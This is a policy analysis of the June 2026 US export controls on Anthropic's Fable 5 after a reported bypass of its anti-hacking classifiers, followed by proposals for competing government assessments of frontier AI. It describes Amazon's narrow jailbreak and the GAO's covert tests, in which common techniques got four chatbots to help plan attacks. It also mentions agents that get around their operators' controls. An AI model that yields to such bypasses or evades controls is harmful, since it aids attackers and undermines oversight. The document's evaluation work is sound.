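On 12 June 2026 the American government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model it had released three days earlier. Officials had heard that users could get around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the reported bypass had produced nothing that other public models couldn't also produce. The controls lasted 18 days, and officials kept the details of their evidence classified.

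### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners to defend computer systems. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra programs, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

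According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff and testers from the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible.

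Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a narrower way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

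*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a slightly different account, in which Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether each company had found a problem independently or whether the calls all went back to one source, as the many reports from Curveball did.

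There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials and argued that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than a universal one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote afterwards that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company denied this in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

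At 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a directive requiring it to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, including Anthropic employees, use either model. The directive applied inside the country because American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

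### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. They were due to meet Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and the two sides had also arranged meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build.

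On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 stayed offline. On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that other agencies had cleared its return but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) had not.

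Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

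None of this shows that the first judgement was wrong. Officials may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had blocked a dangerous bypass, or because they had found out that the bypass was never dangerous. They had also obtained promises that they may have wanted for other reasons. The new classifier doesn't show that the first judgement was right either, because a company whose main product is offline has good reason to fix even a harmless flaw.

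### New danger or old ability?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave other models the same work and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's older models.

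Anthropic had a lot at stake, since investors had valued it at $965 billion in May and it had filed to sell shares to the public. It also chose the models and ran the tests. But the other models were publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat most of the tests, and a false claim would have been risky.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says Anthropic didn't pay her. She has advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which dozens of countries coordinate export controls on arms and related technology. She thought Fable had only done the routine work of defending software, and she called the government's response "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

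Other security specialists agreed with her, and some signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Alex Stamos said in The Atlantic's *This Is How America Loses the AI Race* that the bypass did not seem to have brought out the abilities that made Mythos famous. But Moussouris wrote on Luta Security's website that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. If so, the others could judge from experience what rival models can do, but had to rely on her, Anthropic or the press for what Amazon had found. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent readings would be.

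The tests on other models also show only that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable was ordinary, not that the same technique could have produced nothing more. Fable would have found the flaws in Amazon's report whether the bypass unlocked only routine work or everything Mythos 5 can do. The result therefore can't distinguish the two cases, just as the strong alloy of Iraq's tubes couldn't distinguish rockets from centrifuges. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described all used the flaws in Amazon's report.

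Officials had reasonable grounds for alarm. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release publicly, and that Fable was safe because of its safeguards. Somebody then bypassed those safeguards within two days. The warning also came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it was more credible than the same warning from a rival. A White House spokesperson called the bypass "very serious". These facts justified an urgent investigation but gave little indication of how much the bypass had unlocked.

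Much of what officials said in public was about Anthropic's behaviour. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that one official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness". Even if they were right, a careless company can still have a safe product. Officials also had an unprecedented order to defend, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision.

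### Two standards for acting

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards a government could apply. It could restrict a model only if the model lets an enemy do something existing tools don't, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not others have it. Anthropic's defence works only under the first standard. A serious argument for the second is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late.

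The government's conduct fits the first standard better. It did not restrict GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models, and an official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. By that reasoning, the bypass justified the controls only if it gave users something those other models didn't. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of such bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. These are sensible measures, but a bypass scores low on the first if weaker models can do the same work, so a government that adopted the scale would largely be accepting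 Anthropic's side of the dispute.

### The concern about China

The White House may have had another reason for the controls besides the bypass. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the bypass and the controls.

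Other reports make the suspicion more plausible but don't confirm it. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to get access to Mythos, many of them abroad. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The South Korean company that some outlets named has denied any links to China. Axios reported that the administration had first threatened export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before imposing them.

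The scope of the directive also fits a concern about access. Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but that didn't obviously justify taking Mythos 5 away from partners who were supposed to use it for security work. Restricting Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were worried about who those partners were. A simpler explanation is that officials restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they share an underlying model.

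Officials may therefore have agreed on the controls for different reasons, much as the Energy Department joined the majority on Iraq while rejecting the majority's main evidence. Anthropic could show that the bypass was harmless and still leave the concern about China unresolved, because whether the bypass was dangerous does not depend on whether one foreign customer posed a real problem.

### Who checked Amazon's findings?

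A White House official told Cai and Haslett that Amazon's findings "were run past" the NSA and that "they felt they had 'proof'". It isn't quite clear whether "they" means the agency's specialists or the officials who consulted them. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, read it as the officials. If the NSA saw the findings before the directive, it had them for roughly a day at most. No public account explains who examined them there or whether anyone tried the technique.

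The NSA was not a neutral second reader either. The Washington Post reported that the agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. Its specialists may still have judged the report fairly, but a government should not rely on an agency to check a conclusion it had already reached.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in the decision, which it attributes to a struggle for influence among people close to the president. CAISI seemed a natural choice to consult, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, and had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May (Fortune, 2026). The published accounts of the calls on 11 and 12 June don't mention CAISI's specialists, which suggests that they had little influence but doesn't prove that nobody asked them.

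According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though even very strong safeguards can have one serious hole. Anthropic did not say when the tests took place. If CAISI tested the original safeguards before 12 June, Lutnick could have had an informed second opinion from inside his own department. If not, the government acted before CAISI had tested them. This account of CAISI's judgement also comes from Anthropic, which by then had good reasons to stress agreement with the government. Fortune (2026) pointed out that open hostility could hurt the company's plan to sell shares.

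Outsiders can't resolve these questions because so much is secret. Although Bloomberg obtained a copy, the government did not publish the directive. Anthropic says it contained no specific details of the security concern. Amazon's report, any written advice from the NSA and the evidence about China are not public either. No official has given a probability that the bypass was dangerous, or a level of confidence.

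### A second assessment within days

Restricting the models on 12 June and keeping them restricted until the end of the month were separate decisions. Suppose keeping Fable offline does 1 unit of harm a day, and leaving a serious bypass open would do 20. A suspension is worthwhile on any day when the probability of a serious bypass is above 5%. If officials put that probability at 10% on 12 June, they were right to act by this standard, even if the bypass later proved harmless. But if three days of testing had cut the probability to 2%, they should have restored access on 15 June.

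Testing could have answered the question about the bypass fairly directly. Evaluators would have needed Amazon's report, Fable 5, a copy of Mythos 5 without safeguards and some of the other public models. They could then have chosen tasks that Mythos 5 completes and the other models don't, and tried them on Fable using the bypass. If Fable had completed many of them, Anthropic's main claim would have been wrong. If the evaluators had tried 60 such tasks and Fable had failed them all, they could have said with 95% confidence that the bypass unlocked fewer than 5% of such tasks.

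They could also have looked for signs that someone was already using the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on the safeguards. The model had been public for three days on 12 June, so those records covered the whole period since its release.

CAISI and UK AISI were the best candidates, because both had the skills and UK AISI had already tested Fable's safeguards. In July they needed only seven days to assess Kimi K3, a much broader job. But CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, who had signed the directive. UK AISI was independent of him, but the directive also covered British testers, so they would have needed his approval to use the models. Amazon and Anthropic could have supplied evidence but were poor judges of it, because Amazon had raised the alarm and Anthropic was trying to end it.

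To settle the concern about China, someone would have had to compare Anthropic's customer list and access records with whatever the intelligence agencies knew about those customers, because a technical test would not have answered it. A few people with security clearances could probably have started within days if officials had told them this was one of the questions.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

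Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the last week of June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Officials wanted early access to advanced models to identify threats before wide release, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The government later approved a wider release of GPT-5.6.

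This was a less disruptive way to be cautious. Few customers depended on GPT-5.6 yet, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a model it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could also keep working with approved users while officials decided. But a request carries more weight when the government has just shut down a competitor's model. After the Fable decision, one person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

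The GPT-5.6 request is modest evidence against the theory that officials restricted Fable only because they disliked Anthropic. It fits an official's statement two weeks earlier that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. It doesn't rule out bias, because the government sent OpenAI a request before a wide release but sent Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after Fable was widely released. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, although another source close to the company said only that officials had not objected.

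CAISI had only a peripheral role in this decision too, according to Transformer. Press reports cite general worries about national security, but no test result that led officials to request the delay or to end it. OpenAI's customers therefore could not tell whether the government had found a danger in GPT-5.6 or only wanted time to look for one.

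## How could a government get a competing assessment of frontier AI?

By late 2026 the American government had several ways to learn what a new AI model could do, but no published arrangement gave its leaders two independent answers to the same question. The government already has most of what that would take: people who can test models, a period before release for testing, and an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that reports to Congress rather than the White House. Someone would still have to assign two teams the same question and make sure leaders received both answers.

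### Who can assess a model now

The obvious source of a competing assessment is CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre published assessments of two Chinese models in July, but by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

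CAISI still publishes some guidance. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that get around their operators' controls, written with the NSA and the government's civilian cyber security agency, CISA (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The practices drew partly on its experience of testing frontier models, so the centre evidently still has expertise, but outsiders can't see what it is finding out about particular models.

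Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring it influence and money. Both could happen. Officials hardly involved the centre in the Fable 5 decision, so reporting to the White House might get its results to the people who need them. But staff who report to the people making a decision are badly placed to give a second opinion on it.

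The NSA now has the larger role. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its abilities pass a threshold the agencies set. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the president's science adviser, the national cyber director, CISA's head and others. The order does not provide for recording their disagreements or for a second assessment.

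The White House finished the scheme by early August but had still not published it in September, and neither the government nor the companies have to release results or reveal who took part (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). OpenAI volunteered that it had submitted its Astra model. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or the review period is too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money.

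Some of this secrecy is justified. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledges that adversaries who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. A government can keep its tests secret and still disclose whether it thinks a model is dangerous and how sure it is.

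UK AISI has more money and still publishes assessments. American officials can't fire its staff, which makes it a good source of second opinions for Washington. But it needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and it can lose access when Washington restricts a model, as the controls on Fable showed. It also worked with the American centre on the Kimi K3 assessment, so the two institutes may share some errors.

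More than 100 experts write the International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. They review published research and describe where experts disagree, but they don't test models themselves. Two teams could use the report as common background, but a minister couldn't learn from it what a model released last week can do.

A government could also use private evaluators such as METR. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have promoted independent evaluators, but their companies can limit an evaluator's access or stop using it, as the Associated Press notes. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord and promised audits and third-party evaluations (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). The promise is voluntary, and the administration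 hasn't said how it will check that the companies keep it.

| Assessor | Access to models | Funding | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Developers' agreement | $10 million a year | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Guidance; reports on models halted |
| Testing under Order 14409 | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Existing agency budgets | The NSA's director decides | None required |
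| UK AISI | Developers' agreement for unreleased models | About $80 million a year | British government | Selected assessments |
| GAO | Public products, without asking | Congress | Answers to Congress | Findings, without the methods of attack |
| International AI Safety Report | None of its own | Governments | International panel of experts | Full report |
| METR and other private evaluators | Whatever developers allow | Varies, including donations | Outside government, but dependent on developers for access | Varies |

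### The GAO's covert tests

The GAO got around the problem of access by testing commercial products without asking for permission. In spring 2026 its investigators opened paid accounts with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. They randomly assigned two of the products to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. At first, all four products refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators used common techniques to get past the safeguards, and in under 12 hours each product had given them information that could help an attacker (GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November).

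This is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, since a single success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard. But the small number of tests weakens almost any other conclusion. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the four products.

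Anthropic's best objection was that the tests can't show how much the models helped, because the GAO had not measured what the same people could have done without AI (FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). The GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work (IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*). Yet the GAO said in its own summary for the public that the products put together viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", a claim about speed that the investigators had not tested.

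Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the work, went further, saying a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. But the investigators had assembled the plans themselves, partly from outside sources and their own experience, and some of the models' answers were wrong. For example, one proposed attack date did not match any scheduled event. Within a day of the report's release, public claims were stronger than the evidence supported, much as happened with the summaries of the Iraq estimate.

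The GAO's approach is still useful for a competing assessment. The GAO published its conclusions and the companies' objections but withheld the prompts, showing that a government can report on dangerous abilities without giving instructions to attackers. But it could only test products already on sale, and all four companies said they had improved theirs by the time the results came out. OpenAI repeated the requests behind 325 of the responses with its newer Astra model and got more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

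### Two reports for the president

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August and once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, are outside participants.

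The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The charter reportedly covers cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation, along with risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and water. The Force will also consider whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force is concentrating on how to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

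Those are mostly questions about policy, and none of the four leaders made a career of testing AI models. Before joining the government, Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael was an executive at Uber (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). Their backgrounds matter less if the Force asks specialists for the technical judgements. But if officials with different responsibilities have to agree on a single report, it could easily hide disagreements among those specialists.

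Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House has said little else about it. He is therefore due to receive two assessments of AI risk, but they will compete only if the two groups answer the same questions and work separately. Sacks may link the groups, because the Associated Press says he also serves on the council.

No published account of either report mentions a procedure for dissent or a second team, but the White House has released few details, so there may be one. Clayton has a legal duty to provide for alternative analysis in the intelligence agencies, but it doesn't obviously apply to a policy task force. He has said that AI governance could borrow from how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. That could be a promising start, since the Fed's 2011 guidance on banks' financial models called for "effective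 challenge" by informed people who had not built the models.

The simplest improvement would be to give the Force and the science advisers the same three or four questions and ask each group to write down its probabilities before seeing the other's. This would cost almost nothing and delay neither report.

### Proposals for better assessments

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under Order 14409, the NSA both helps set the standard for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it. No outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies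 would still make the final decision. The federation also wants public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

This would make the assessment more independent of the developers, but not of the Defense Department, which contains the NSA and would choose the centres. A centre that relies on the department for its next contract may hesitate to contradict it. Congress could reduce this problem by having someone outside the department choose the assessors for a fixed term.

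The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's centre at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. That is more than eight times the centre's current budget and about the same as that of its British equivalent. The think tank also wants the White House to set out which agency is responsible for what, and intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI development. It says policymakers can't judge claims about rapid progress from open letters and companies' private studies alone. More money would help the centre test models properly, but even with better tests and direct access to officials, it can still give them a single overconfident answer.

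In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Hoover Institution, 2024), the historian Philip Zelikow and three co-authors argued that the government must be able to assess the gravest dangers of frontier AI for itself and cannot leave this to the companies. They were right that companies have a stake in the answer, but governments can have one too, as the disputes over Iraq and Fable showed. Building a strong official assessor therefore makes it more important to have somebody else check its work.

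### Two teams and one question

Suppose a developer has submitted a new model and the government wants to know whether it gives novices serious help with cyberattacks. The following exercise would fit within the 30 days allowed by Order 14409 if officials had done most of the preparation beforehand.

#### Agreeing on the wording

"Serious help" could mean almost anything, so the two teams would first have to agree on a question that a test can answer. For example:

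*Will people with no hacking experience who use this model for five days break into a defended test network at least three times as often as similar people who use a search engine and the best models already public?*

The comparison with existing tools provides the baseline that the GAO's tests lacked. The official making the decision should choose the figure of three before anyone sees a result. The teams also have to say which version of the model they mean, which here is the one the developer plans to sell, with its safeguards.

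#### Choosing the teams

The organisers could ask a dozen or more specialists to write down a rough probability of serious help, then recruit four who think it likely and four who think it unlikely. Each team would get two from each side, chosen by lot. Without this rule, drawing lots would split the sides unevenly about half the time.

Nobody could then pick a team for its conclusion. The main complaint about Team B's membership was that this had happened. A government could still stack the list of candidates. To prevent this, it could leave the nominations to a body outside the administration, such as the National Academies, or have the two parties in Congress each nominate half. The organisers should publish the first round of probabilities with the results, so readers can see how much opinions varied.

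Few people know enough about both hacking and frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or received money from one. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave out much of the best expertise. It would be better to exclude only people with a direct financial interest in the model, disclose the others' connections, and choose people with different connections, which do less harm when they don't all favour the same answer. For example, a researcher at a federally funded centre depends on the Defense Department, a British tester depends on developers for access, and a university professor may have a grant from an AI company.

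Using different methods would also help, because a second team adds little if it makes the same errors as the first. One team could start with the model's test results and the other with records of real break-ins, where attackers had to deal with alarms and suspicious staff.

#### Getting the evidence

Both teams need the same material: the version of the model planned for sale, a copy without safeguards, the developer's own test results, any reports of misuse, and any relevant intelligence the agencies have. They should also get complete records of test attempts. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that looking only at the final result can hide a serious mistake along the way. The teams would also need the records to judge whether a novice who broke into the network did so because of the model's advice, since the novice might have succeeded in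 spite of it.

The developer holds most of this evidence and, under the present scheme, can refuse to share it. The government can make refusing less attractive. If a developer withholds the copy of its model without safeguards, both teams should say so on the first page and explain how much this widens their uncertainty. An official who would act at a 20% probability might then restrict a model that full access could have cleared. Once the model is on sale, the GAO or anyone else can also test the public version without permission. The developer should be able to correct factual errors in both drafts and have its comments printed in the report, but not change a judgement.

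#### Writing down probabilities

Each member writes down a probability before discussing the question with anyone, and each team then agrees on a team probability. The teams give all these figures to a third party, such as the GAO, before they meet. Nobody can later pretend to have agreed all along, and a confident speaker on one team can't influence the other team's submitted figures.

A single probability doesn't reveal why the teams differ, so they should also estimate its main parts. Suppose both teams put a 90% chance on novices getting past the safeguards. The team that began with test results gives an 80% chance that the model's help would then be good enough, and the team that began with real break-ins gives 30%. Their overall probabilities are:

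0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

The teams disagree only about what happens when a network has defenders, so they don't need to spend any of their remaining time arguing about safeguards.

#### Testing what divides them

The teams can now design a test together. They could give 20 novices the copy without safeguards and count how many break into the defended network. Suppose 10% of similar novices succeed with existing tools, and the teams agree to consider only two possibilities, that the model raises this rate to 30% or that it makes no difference. The chance that at least four of the 20 succeed is 89% if the model raises the rate and 13% if it doesn't.

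Four or more successes would therefore be about 6.7 times as likely if the model gives serious help, and three or fewer would be about eight times as likely if it doesn't. The teams would update as follows:

| Probability of serious help | Team that began with tests | Team that began with break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the joint test | 72% | 27% |
| If at least 4 of 20 novices succeed | 87% | 67% |
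| If 3 or fewer succeed | 30% | 5% |

The two teams would still disagree after either result. But if the government would delay the model's release at any probability above 50%, either result would move the teams from opposite sides of that threshold to the same side. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk found no such test because its participants mostly disagreed about events decades away. When the question is about a current model, one small experiment may be enough for the government to decide.

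This works only if the teams already know how often novices succeed with existing tools. If they had to measure that rate in the same trial, they would need about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%. With only 20 in each group, they would miss it roughly two times in three. The larger trial need not be expensive, since paying 124 people $2,000 each would cost about $250,000, or 2.5% of CAISSI's budget, although staff and equipment would add to this. The government could also test the group that doesn't use the new model ahead of time and use its results for several models, repeating the test when better public tools appeared.

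#### Delivering both answers

The decision-maker should get both assessments on the same day, in one document. The first page would give the agreed question, the two probabilities, each team's confidence and a short statement of their remaining disagreements, signed by both teams. Each team could add a one-page reply to the other. Any one-paragraph summary by an official should include both probabilities. The relevant committees of Congress should receive the same document, so that nobody can quietly leave out the less welcome assessment.

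Team members would need security clearances, which can take months, so officials should clear a pool of candidates before a model arrives. Most of the first page could be public. As in the GAO's report, the government could publish the question, the probabilities and the reasons for disagreement while withholding the attack methods and the details of the test network.

Delay is a more serious objection, because a month is a long time in this industry. The teams could spend the first two weeks working separately, two days comparing their views, ten days on the joint test and the rest writing. This schedule is too slow for an emergency like the one over Fable, but the assessment could still inform a decision to extend a restriction. If the teams ran out of time, they should deliver the probabilities they had and note which test was unfinished.

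#### Scoring the teams

Six months later, people who belonged to neither team could run a larger laboratory trial to settle the agreed question. The trial would work whether or not the government had restricted the model, as long as the developer kept a copy. The number of real attacks would be a less reliable measure. If the government had restricted the model, an absence of attacks wouldn't show that the model was harmless, and if the model was unrestricted, investigators often couldn't tell which tools an attacker had used.

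To learn which team was better, the government would need to repeat the exercise with other models. Each time, the teams could also make several smaller forecasts, such as how many of the 20 novices will succeed or whether the developer will fix a particular bypass within a month. Officials could check these forecasts quickly and would have a record to consult before the next decision.

Congress might have to require all this, because leaders may not ask for it. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a law requiring more rigorous testing, according to FedScoop. Such a law could require a competing assessment whenever the government restricts a frontier model for more than a few days, or whenever the NSA's director finds that a model passes the threshold. A fixed trigger would be stronger than the intelligence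 agencies' existing duty to consider alternatives "as appropriate".
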